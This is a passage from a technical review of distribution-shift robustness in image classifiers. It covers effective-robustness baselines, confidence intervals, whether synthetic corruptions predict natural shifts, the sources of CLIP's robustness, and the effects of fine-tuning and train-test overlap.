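Any search for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so it needs controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive trend, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had correlations near zero, so the results do not simply reflect difficult images or wrong labels. Testing on separate models also guards against chance results from the particular models chosen, but it does not show that new images of the same kind would behave the same way. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the published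 abstract that the overall trend "can be" an artifact of mixing different examples. In their preprint they wrote "is often", a claim that is harder to support from seven test settings.

### Models trained on different data

So far, "ordinary accuracy" has meant accuracy on data like the training data. This definition is ambiguous when the two models were trained on different datasets. CLIP was trained on image-caption pairs, but researchers commonly used ImageNet as the ordinary test for CLIP-like models and found large effective robustness.

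Suppose a model trained on web images scores 70% on ImageNet, 80% on held-out web images and 65% on a shifted test set. If ImageNet is the ordinary test, the invented baseline predicts 56.2% on the shifted set, so the model's effective robustness is +8.8 points. If the held-out web images are the ordinary test, the same baseline predicts 68.7%, and effective robustness falls to −3.7 points.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found this reversal when they compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, and the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when YFCC was. Each group scored low on the other group's data, which lowered its predicted accuracy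 on ImageNetV2 and made its actual accuracy look better by comparison.

Their solution is to use both ordinary tests at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on them, the baseline becomes

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b,$$

which is a plane instead of a line. To fit it, they trained models on each collection separately and on mixtures of the two, in varying amounts. YFCC and LAION, another web collection, have captions instead of category labels, so Shi and colleagues made the extra test sets by matching captions to the names of ImageNet categories.

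The table shows average effective robustness over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, in percentage points.

| Models | ImageNet as the only ordinary test | Two ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| ImageNet models in the same comparison | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| CLIP trained on LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet models in the same comparison | −5.05 | −0.02 |

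Predictions also became much more accurate. For ImageNet-R in the LAION comparison, $R^2$ rose from 0.216 to 0.982, and the average prediction error fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. Despite the zero for LAION, those models were still 1.8 points above the plane on ObjectNet and 1.1 below it on ImageNet-Sketch.

Those figures describe the same models that Shi and colleagues used to fit the plane, which makes small deviations more likely. Models left out of the fit are a harder test. For LAION-trained models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, but it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R. Some models fine-tuned from CLIP still had an average of 4.7 points. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the fine-tuned models, because it is unclear what counts as their training distribution.

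The adjustment suggests that web-trained models owe their advantage on sketches to their training data rather than to CLIP's way of learning, though their accuracy on sketches is still real. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports this explanation by showing that CLIP models trained on only photographs or only renditions generalized about as poorly as ImageNet models. The source of the advantage matters to a researcher claiming that a training method creates robustness, but a developer choosing a finished model can ignore it.

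The method requires knowing every model's training data, so it does not apply directly to models whose developers keep that data private. It also assumes that the two ordinary tests resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted test. Adding a third collection is possible in principle, but fitting a good baseline would take many more trained models.

### Confidence intervals and what to report

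Taori and colleagues put a Clopper-Pearson interval around each accuracy, covering the true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with the number of right answers. At 75% accuracy, a 95% interval extends about 0.8 points either way with 10,000 images, and about 2.5 points with the 1,109 images of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Taori and colleagues used 99.5% intervals, which is sensible with 204 models, because at the 95% level about ten models would have intervals that miss the true value.

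Effective robustness is less certain than either accuracy, because errors in the ordinary score and in the fitted line affect it too. If the two test sets contain different images, the standard errors (SE) combine roughly as

$$\text{SE}(\rho)^2\approx \text{SE}(\text{acc}_2)^2+\beta'(\text{acc}_1)^2\,\text{SE}(\text{acc}_1)^2+\text{SE}(\beta)^2,$$

where $\beta'$ is the slope of the baseline in percentage terms. For model A the slope is about 1.34, so an error of one point in ordinary accuracy moves the prediction by 1.34 points. With 10,000 images in each test set, A's effective robustness is $6.3\pm1.4$ before allowing for error in the line. By this standard, EfficientNet-L2's 1.1 points on ImageNetV2 could easily be chance.

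To estimate the error in the line, Taori and colleagues refitted it to 1,000 random resamples of the baseline models and reported a 95% band. This band only partly reflects how the choice of baseline models affects the line. If the models are all closely related, resampling them will not show how a different kind of model would behave. The intervals that Salaudeen and colleagues put around their correlations have the same problem, since thousands of variants of a few architectures carry less information than thousands of unrelated models.

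When two models are tested on the same images, their separate confidence intervals don't show how uncertain the difference between their scores is. Suppose models A and B both classify 10,000 shifted images, and only B is right on 300 of them and only A on 200. B's accuracy is then one percentage point higher. Their separate intervals would overlap, but the difference depends only on the 500 images that just one model classifies correctly, and its 95% interval is about 0.6 to 1.4 points. Analysts should compare the models image by image, or repeatedly resample the images and recompute both scores each time. These methods account for the choice of test images but not for the randomness of training, which can only be measured with several training runs.

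A published comparison should include both accuracies for each model, and for the original model if someone modified it. Readers can then compute the drop and relative robustness themselves, or apply another baseline. Reporting effective robustness also requires the list of baseline models, their training data, the fitted slope and intercept, and a plot of the points. The plot shows whether there is a rising line and whether the new model falls within the range of the baseline models, since the line is an extrapolation beyond their highest accuracy. If labels for the shifted data are scarce, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows how to check for a line without them, using how often pairs of networks give the same answer on ordinary and on shifted data. This agreement tends to follow a line when accuracy does. Where there is no rising line, it is better to omit $\rho$ and report accuracy under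 shift separately for each hospital, region or type of image.

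## Checking whether artificial tests predict natural robustness

Artificial tests are easy to make, so developers want to know whether a model that copes with blurred or noisy copies of old photographs will also cope with new ones. In 2020, two research groups gave apparently opposite answers. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial shifts only weakly predicted robustness to natural ones, while Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that artificial tests track real-world performance.

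### Correlations across 204 models

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test settings. For both artificial and natural tests, they computed each model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. They correlated the artificial and natural results, leaving out the standard models because those define the baseline. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. A correlation of 0.24 means one quantity accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

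Without the correction for ordinary accuracy, the link would have looked much stronger. If accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy on new photographs each correlate at 0.95 with ordinary accuracy but are otherwise unrelated, they will still correlate with each other at about 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. This effect may have inflated the results of an earlier video study by Gu and colleagues, who reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video frames and accuracy under color changes. Taori and colleagues found such correlations to be only 0.1 to 0.5 in their own data. They give two likely reasons for the difference, which are that the earlier study lacked the correction and that their own videos were more carefully cleaned.

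The table gives some of the correlations from their appendix, where the averages differ slightly from those in the main text. "Saved" means the corrupted pictures were stored as compressed files, and "in memory" means they were not. The video columns refer to ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

| Artificial test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video, central frame | Video, worst nearby frame | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
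| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Average of adversarial attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| Brightness, saved | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Brightness, in memory | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian blur, saved | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian blur, in memory | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.67 | 0.47 | −0.05 |
| Gaussian noise, saved | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
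| Contrast, saved | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.61 | 0.15 |

Brightness and Gaussian blur predicted the results on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet better than the average of all corruptions did. But the appendix compares more than 40 artificial measures with seven natural ones, so a few would correlate well by chance. The highest correlations also depend on the file format. For ObjectNet, the correlation with brightness falls from 0.48 to 0.11 when the program doesn't save the pictures first, which is hard to explain if brightness itself accounts for the correlation.

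A correlation also doesn't show that training against a corruption will improve natural robustness. One network in the study was trained on pictures with altered color saturation. It lost only 1 point of accuracy when the test pictures had altered saturation, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

Another possible cause of the low correlations for ImageNetV2 is that there was little effective robustness to predict. The listed models' effective robustness there ranges only from −1.35 to +2.09 points, and the standard error of an accuracy measured on 10,000 images is about half a point, so noise would weaken any correlation that exists. On the central frames of YTBB-Robust, where several networks gained 5 points or more, the correlation with average corruption robustness was 0.50. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed pictures was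 6.3 points more accurate on those frames than an ordinary one, but had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The frames come from YouTube videos, so compression is probably part of that natural shift.

### DeepAugment, AugMix and real blurry photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether training methods that help on artificial tests also help on natural ones. Two of the methods, AugMix and their own DeepAugment, alter the training pictures.

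AugMix applies short random chains of simple operations, such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of color levels. It then blends the results with the original:

$$x'=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,g_i(x).$$

Each $g_i$ is one chain of operations. The weights $w_i$ are random and add up to one, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original remains. The training loss also penalizes differences between the network's predictions for the original and the altered versions.

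DeepAugment distorts training pictures by passing them through a deliberately damaged neural network that outputs images. Hendrycks and colleagues used one network built for image compression and another built to sharpen low-resolution pictures. They damaged each network by setting some of its weights or internal signals to zero, reversing their signs or rearranging them. The output still shows the object, but with strange colors, smears and textures. The classifier trains on both the distorted and the clean pictures. A variant with random, untrained networks worked about as well on ImageNet-R (57.6% error, against 57.8% for the original method), so the variety of distortions seems to matter more than what the image networks have learned.

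For natural tests, they used ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images, the 1,000 blurry photographs they had collected from Flickr. The figures below are percentages, and lower is better. The networks are versions of ResNet-50 except the last, which is larger.

| Training | Clean error | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-C blurs, error | Real Blurry Images, error | ImageNet-R, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
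| Ordinary | 23.9 | 76.7 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| Pretraining on 10 times more labelled data | 22.4 | 65.8 | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 |
| Self-attention layers added | 22.4 | 70.0 | 62 | 56.5 | 63.2 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 94.0 | 74 | 71.6 | 68.6 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Style transfer (repainting in artistic styles) | 25.4 | 69.3 | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
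| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| Ordinary, ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 58 | 54.3 | 58.7 |

Every method that lowered the error on ImageNet-C also lowered it on the real blurry photographs. Across the ten networks, the correlation between the two blur columns is 0.87, or 0.94 without the adversarially trained network. DeepAugment with AugMix had the best result despite making slightly more errors on clean images than ordinary training did, so ordinary accuracy can't explain its success. On ImageNet-R, it cut the error from 63.9% to 53.2%, again without any gain on ordinary images from the same categories.

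The ranking of the networks carried over from artificial to real blur much better than the size of the gain did. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 20 points on artificial blur and by 7 on real blur. A developer with only the artificial test could have picked the best of these networks, but would have expected almost three times the improvement seen on real blur.

### How far the two groups disagree

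The groups agree on most of the facts. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own study and confirmed the gain. With DeepAugment and AugMix, a ResNeXt-101 had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R and a ResNet-50 had 10.2. They found that DeepAugment provided no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues report that data augmentation helped little on ImageNet-A, on clothing photographs or on shopfronts in a new country.

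Some of the apparent conflict comes from timing. Hendrycks and colleagues were answering an early version of the paper by Taori and colleagues, whose natural tests were ImageNetV2 and video frames. They present ImageNet-R as clear evidence against the view that robustness interventions "cannot help with natural distribution shifts". One good counterexample is enough to refute that view, and their ImageNet-R result is one. The same result does not refute the weaker claim in the published version, that there is "often little to no transfer".

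The remaining disagreement is about which natural shifts matter. Paintings, toys and blurry snapshots differ from ImageNet in texture and fine detail, which image corruptions also change. ImageNetV2 has new photographs of the same kind as ImageNet's, and ObjectNet changes rooms and viewpoints, which noise and blur do not imitate. Someone building a search engine for artwork should give more weight to ImageNet-R, and someone building a household robot should give more to ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues overstated their results when they called them a "resounding validation" of artificial tests in general, since their own shopfront results contradict that claim.

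The correlation also depends on which models are included. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R across all the non-standard models, but 0.76 when they excluded adversarially trained models and those with extra training data. The same artificial test could therefore work well for comparing augmentation methods but poorly for comparing an augmented model with an adversarially trained one.

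### What robustness scores add to ordinary accuracy

In a third study from 2020, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues examined whether robustness tests give a developer information that ordinary accuracy does not. They evaluated 39 models with 23 robustness measures, and all the measures ranked the models in much the same order. This agreement could mean that artificial tests predict natural robustness, but it could also arise because models with higher ordinary accuracy score better on every measure.

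To separate the two, Djolonga and colleagues sorted the models into 12 groups by training method and fitted a simple classifier to predict each model's group from its ImageNet accuracy. Adding a robustness score to the classifier's inputs improved the predictions only a little. Scores from new datasets and video helped more than scores from tests derived from ImageNet pictures. This measures usefulness indirectly, because a score can matter to users even if it doesn't help identify how a model was trained. The result also depends heavily on the choice of models, since there were only 39 across the 12 groups.

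They also found that enlarging the test pictures and fine-tuning the network for the new size often raised accuracy substantially on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. This rarely helped on ImageNet-C, whose pictures are cropped to 224 pixels, so enlarging them adds no information. A developer who relied on ImageNet-C would have rejected a change that helps on real photographs.

A more specific artificial test can cover some of what ImageNet-C leaves out. Djolonga and colleagues built SI-SCORE, a set of 611,608 images, by pasting 614 cut-out objects onto 867 backgrounds and varying each object's size, position or rotation. This makes it possible to see where a model is weak. For example, of two ResNet-50s that differed only in how they rescale their internal signals, one was stronger on small objects and the other on large ones. Larger models trained on more data were less sensitive to all three factors.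 Size and rotation also vary in ObjectNet, so SI-SCORE is a more plausible proxy for it than noise is, although the study doesn't test this directly.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

Laugros and colleagues accept that the usual collections of corruptions are imperfect proxies for natural shifts and try to build better ones. They reason that natural shifts change many features at once, so a test should cover many kinds of damage and weight each kind equally. ImageNet-C, for example, has three types of noise, and a model that handles one will often handle the others.

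To find out which corruptions duplicate each other, they use an overlapping score. For corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train one network on clean pictures ($s$), one with $c_1$ added to its training ($m_1$) and one with $c_2$ added ($m_2$). If $R^m_c$ is network $m$'s accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy, the score is

$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

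Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested one. Suppose the clean network keeps 40% of its accuracy under $c_2$, training on $c_2$ raises this to 80%, and training on $c_1$ raises it to 60%. The first fraction is then $(60 - 40)/(80 - 40) = 0.5$. If the second fraction is also 0.5, the score is 0.5.

They computed this score for every pair of 40 corruptions and grouped those with similar patterns of overlap. This gave six categories: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artifacts, color distortions and a mixed category for the rest. The grouping also held for 21 other models. Robustness to two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for two from different categories.

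They then drew random sets of corruptions, $k$ from each of $n$ categories, and correlated the accuracy drop on each set with the drop on five natural tests. The figures for random sets are averages over 1,000 sets.

| Natural test | 2 categories, 3 each | 6 categories, 1 each | 6 categories, 3 each | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.667 | 0.701 | 0.729 | 0.642 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.565 |
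| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.651 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.641 |
| ObjectNet | 0.695 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.807 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.691 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.857 |
| Mean | 0.668 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 0.702 |

Sets of six corruptions predicted natural robustness better when they covered six categories than when they covered two. Larger sets did better still. Among 12-corruption sets, the mean correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as the sets became less balanced. ImageNet-Syn2Nat, one proposed selection of 18 corruptions, had a mean correlation of 0.748.

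The advice to cover many kinds of damage is sensible, but these correlations probably overstate how well the sets predict robustness. The correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 is 0.857 here but about 0.24 in the study by Taori and colleagues. The two studies use different models and also correlate different quantities, because Laugros and colleagues use the plain drop in accuracy. Their models include a ResNet-18 and a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram pictures, which they describe as comparable in ordinary accuracy, but Taori and colleagues measured about 70% for the first kind of model and 84% for the second. A weaker model may lose more accuracy on every test, which would raise the correlations. The improvement over ImageNet-C is also small for a sample of 21 models, and it reverses on ImageNetV2 and slightly on ObjectNet.

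### Why a gain carries over, or doesn't

One explanation for DeepAugment's success on ImageNet-R is that image classifiers rely too much on texture. A 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularized this idea, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Standard networks tended to classify the pictures by texture, while people tended to go by shape. A network that recognizes a cat by its fur will fail on an embroidered cat. Training on pictures with distorted textures should therefore help networks recognize embroidered objects but not shopfronts in other countries, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that pattern.

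More recent evidence casts doubt on the texture account. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the mixed pictures favoured texture because the second object's texture also covered the background. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed out the textures. It kept 83% when they cut the pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up small shapes. People kept 76% with the 6 × 6 grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

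However, the 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable because, by their own measures, the filter left about half of the texture while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. DeepAugment probably distorts local shapes as well as textures, so its gains on ImageNet-R are consistent with either explanation. The comparison between fields may be more useful for test builders. Medical models relied more on color and satellite-image models more on texture, so a corruption that matters for everyday photographs may not test the main weakness of a model in another field.

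Another explanation uses spatial frequency, which describes how quickly brightness changes across a picture. Sharp edges and grain have high frequencies, and gradual shading has low ones. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how much of a corruption $C$ is fine detail with the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}.$$

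Here $X$ is the original picture, $C(X)-X$ is what the corruption changed, and $H$ keeps only the high frequencies. The ratio is high for noise and low for fog and contrast changes.

Yin and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise, like adversarial training, teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse structure. This helps with noise and many blurs but hurts accuracy on corruptions that affect coarse structure. In one case on small images, adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. This trade-off probably explains why Taori and colleagues found that results on the worst nearby video frame have a strong positive correlation with results on noise but a strong negative one with results on contrast. Adversarially trained networks do well on the video test and on noise but badly on contrast, so this one family of models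 can produce both correlations.

Varied augmentation is one way to avoid the trade-off. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) shows that AugMix makes a network less sensitive to disturbances at some middle and high frequencies.

But frequency doesn't explain everything. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes such failures to the damage low-frequency disturbances do to an image's normal statistics. The ratio also requires the original of each picture. A natural photograph of fog has no fog-free original, so the method can't directly show whether artificial fog matches real fog.

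Robustness to one artificial distortion may not carry over to another that looks similar. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on one distortion at a time and tested them on others. The networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, which adds a small random amount to every pixel. Both kinds of noise are fine-grained, so frequency alone would suggest some transfer. Training on artificial snow may therefore not prepare a model for real snow.

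### Tests on newer models

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* repeats the comparison for models that label every pixel of a street scene. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary driving pictures. The artificial test applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes pictures at severity 3. The natural test was ACDC, a set of photographs of similar scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over categories.

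| Artificial corruption | Natural condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The paper's results don't support its conclusion that nobody needs to "go into the wild" for shifted pictures. The average looks reassuring, but artificial fog would have given a team little help in choosing a model for foggy roads. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, which suggests that a corruption shouldn't be trusted to predict a real condition just because they share a name. The weak result for night is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The correlations also use raw scores, so much of the 0.759 may come from some models being better overall. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports the same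 comparison within a larger set of tests, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

In contrast, *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers, a newer type of image network, after different kinds of training, and finds that the models ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. The paper leaves the reason open because this part of the comparison used only one fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch. It also reports that one network's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 64.5% partway through training to 70.7% at the end, so when a finished model is compared with an unfinished one, the effect of extra training can be mistaken for a difference in robustness.

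For models trained on huge web collections, the artificial and natural tests may both no longer measure robustness to distribution shift. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that the well-known tests were designed as shifts relative to ImageNet, and these models have trained on far more than ImageNet.

### Validating a proxy for a particular use

The evidence doesn't support a general rule for or against artificial tests, so developers have to check whether their own tests predict natural robustness. Suppose a company makes a phone app that identifies plants, and many users send blurry pictures. The company wants to use artificial blur to compare new versions of its model.

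1. Collect and label a sample of the natural shift. With 1,000 real blurry plant pictures, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of about 3 points either way. The artificial test can't be checked without such a sample.
2. Gather models that differ in the ways future candidates will differ. If the company will choose between augmentation methods, it should validate the test on those, and all the models should have finished training. Twenty models are barely enough, since a measured correlation of 0.5 would then be compatible with true values from about 0.07 to 0.77.
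3. Score every model on clean pictures, on the natural sample, and on each corruption at each severity separately. Dünkel and colleagues found that model rankings can change with severity, even for a simple contrast change, and an average hides this.
4. Remove the effect of ordinary accuracy. If $r_{an}$ is the correlation between artificial and natural accuracy, and $r_{ao}$ and $r_{no}$ are their correlations with ordinary accuracy, the partial correlation is

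   $$r_{an\cdot o}=\frac{r_{an}-r_{ao}\,r_{no}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ao}^2)(1-r_{no}^2)}}.$$

With $r_{an}=0.85$, $r_{ao}=0.9$ and $r_{no}=0.8$, the result is 0.50, which means much of the 0.85 came from some models being better overall. It also helps to plot the points, because one unusual family of models can create or hide a correlation.
5. If the company tries 40 corruptions and keeps the best, it should check that one on models and photographs it did not use in the selection.
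6. The company should train a model with and without a change that improves the artificial score, and measure both versions on the natural sample. This would have revealed that the saturation-trained network's large artificial gain brought almost no improvement on video. It also shows how many points of natural improvement to expect from each point of artificial improvement.

If the proxy passes, the company can use it for routine comparisons between similar models and keep the natural sample for release decisions. It should repeat the check when it changes the architecture or the training data, or when users start sending a different kind of picture. If the partial correlation is close to zero, enlarging the natural sample is a better use of money than adding corruptions.

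## Checking whether a test is still new to the model

The same test can be a distribution shift for one model and not for another, because a shift is a difference from the training data. Sketches are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but a model trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures has seen many drawings. If that model scores well on sketches, it may have learned to recognize objects in an unfamiliar style, or it may just have been trained on sketches.

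### Early gains from extra data

Taori and colleagues found that extra training data was the only intervention that improved robustness on several natural tests, but the gains varied by test and by model. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points. Of two networks trained on a Google dataset of 300 million images, one gained about a point and the other nothing. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and toys, extra data added up to 29.1 points.

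The amount of data doesn't explain these differences. Training networks on fewer ImageNet pictures per category didn't change their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness also stayed the same when Taori and colleagues trained networks on 500, 250 and 125 categories and tested them all on the same 125, although accuracy varied. These experiments only removed data from ImageNet, so they show that more data from the same source doesn't help, but they didn't test the effect of data from another source.

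### CLIP and five explanations for its robustness

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), brought much larger gains. It learned from 400 million web pictures by matching each one to its caption. To classify a picture, a user writes a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the description that fits best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled ImageNet examples. Across seven natural tests, zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

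CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training pictures, where they came from, the captions used in training, the written descriptions used in testing, and the matching objective.

To separate the effect of captions from that of images, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained the same kind of network on these images twice, once with the captions and once with the category labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line on most natural tests, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

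In another experiment, the researchers kept the web pictures but removed most of the language. They used YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP-style training produces robustness. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

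Rewording the test descriptions gave no real gain either, and other matching objectives produced little or no robustness when the training pictures came from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training pictures explains almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly by letting developers use varied, unlabelled pictures.

The YFCC experiment is the more convincing of the two. In the caption experiment, the best model trained on the Flickr text alone reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so the result is weak evidence about accurate models. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reopened the question of whether captions help. The work of Fang and colleagues also doesn't show which property of the pictures matters. Web photographs may be more varied than ImageNet's, or web collections may contain the tests' sketches and paintings, which are supposed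 to be new to the model.

### What fine-tuning does to robustness

Developers often adapt a pretrained model to a specific task, which can reduce its effective robustness. When CLIP's developers fitted a new final classifier on the ImageNet training set, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose clearly on ImageNetV2, the test most like ImageNet. It fell on four other tests, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

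Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. They fine-tuned networks that Google had pretrained on its 300 million images. Effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning, then declined. By the end it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

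Effective robustness can decline while accuracy under shift is still rising, and that is what happened here. The baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 is

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x)=0.9225\,\text{logit}(x)-0.4896.$$

The baseline predicts 62.8% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model with 75% on ImageNet, and 75.2% for one with 85%. Suppose a network scores 75% on ImageNet and 66% on ImageNetV2 halfway through fine-tuning, then 85% and 75.2% at the end. Its effective robustness drops from 3.2 points to zero, yet it classifies about nine more of every hundred ImageNetV2 images correctly. A developer has reason to stop early only if accuracy falls on the kind of data they expect the model to be used on, as CLIP's did on ObjectNet.

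Larger and more varied pretraining data raised the peak. At its peak, the best network was right on 237 of the images that every standard model in the comparison got wrong, about 10% of them. This could make it useful in combination with other models.

Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve effective robustness by mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. For a ResNet-18 moving from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, this kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% instead of 39%, but preserved none of the effective robustness. Changing the order of easy and difficult examples didn't preserve it either.

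*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports an average out-of-distribution score of 73% for fine-tuning a whole network and 61% for training only the final layer. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because scores that large cannot be effective robustness. A developer choosing between the two methods should compare accuracy on the shift they expect.

### Removing copies and lookalikes from the training data

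The simplest way for a test to lose its novelty is for its pictures to appear in the training data. CLIP's developers searched for such copies in 35 datasets and split each dataset into overlapping and clean examples. If a share $q$ of the examples overlaps, the copies inflate the total score by

$$\text{acc}_{\text{all}}-\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}=q\,\big(\text{acc}_{\text{overlap}}-\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

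The median overlap was 2.2%. The largest detected inflation in accuracy was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap, which implies CLIP was about 5 points more accurate on the overlapping photographs than on the rest. The comparison assumes overlapping and clean examples are equally difficult, and they may not be. In one video dataset, many of the supposed copies were black frames, and accuracy on the overlapping examples was about 20% lower.

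A training picture can help a model on a test picture without being a copy of it, so Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, also removed lookalikes. They first cut LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, to about 200 million pictures by removing near-repeats.

To compare two pictures, they ran both through a CLIP model and measured how similar its internal descriptions were. Call this similarity $s(t,x)$ for a test picture $t$ and a training picture $x$. The closest match to test picture $t_i$ in a training set $\mathcal D$ has similarity

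$$s_i(\mathcal D)=\max_{x\in\mathcal D}s(t_i,x).$$

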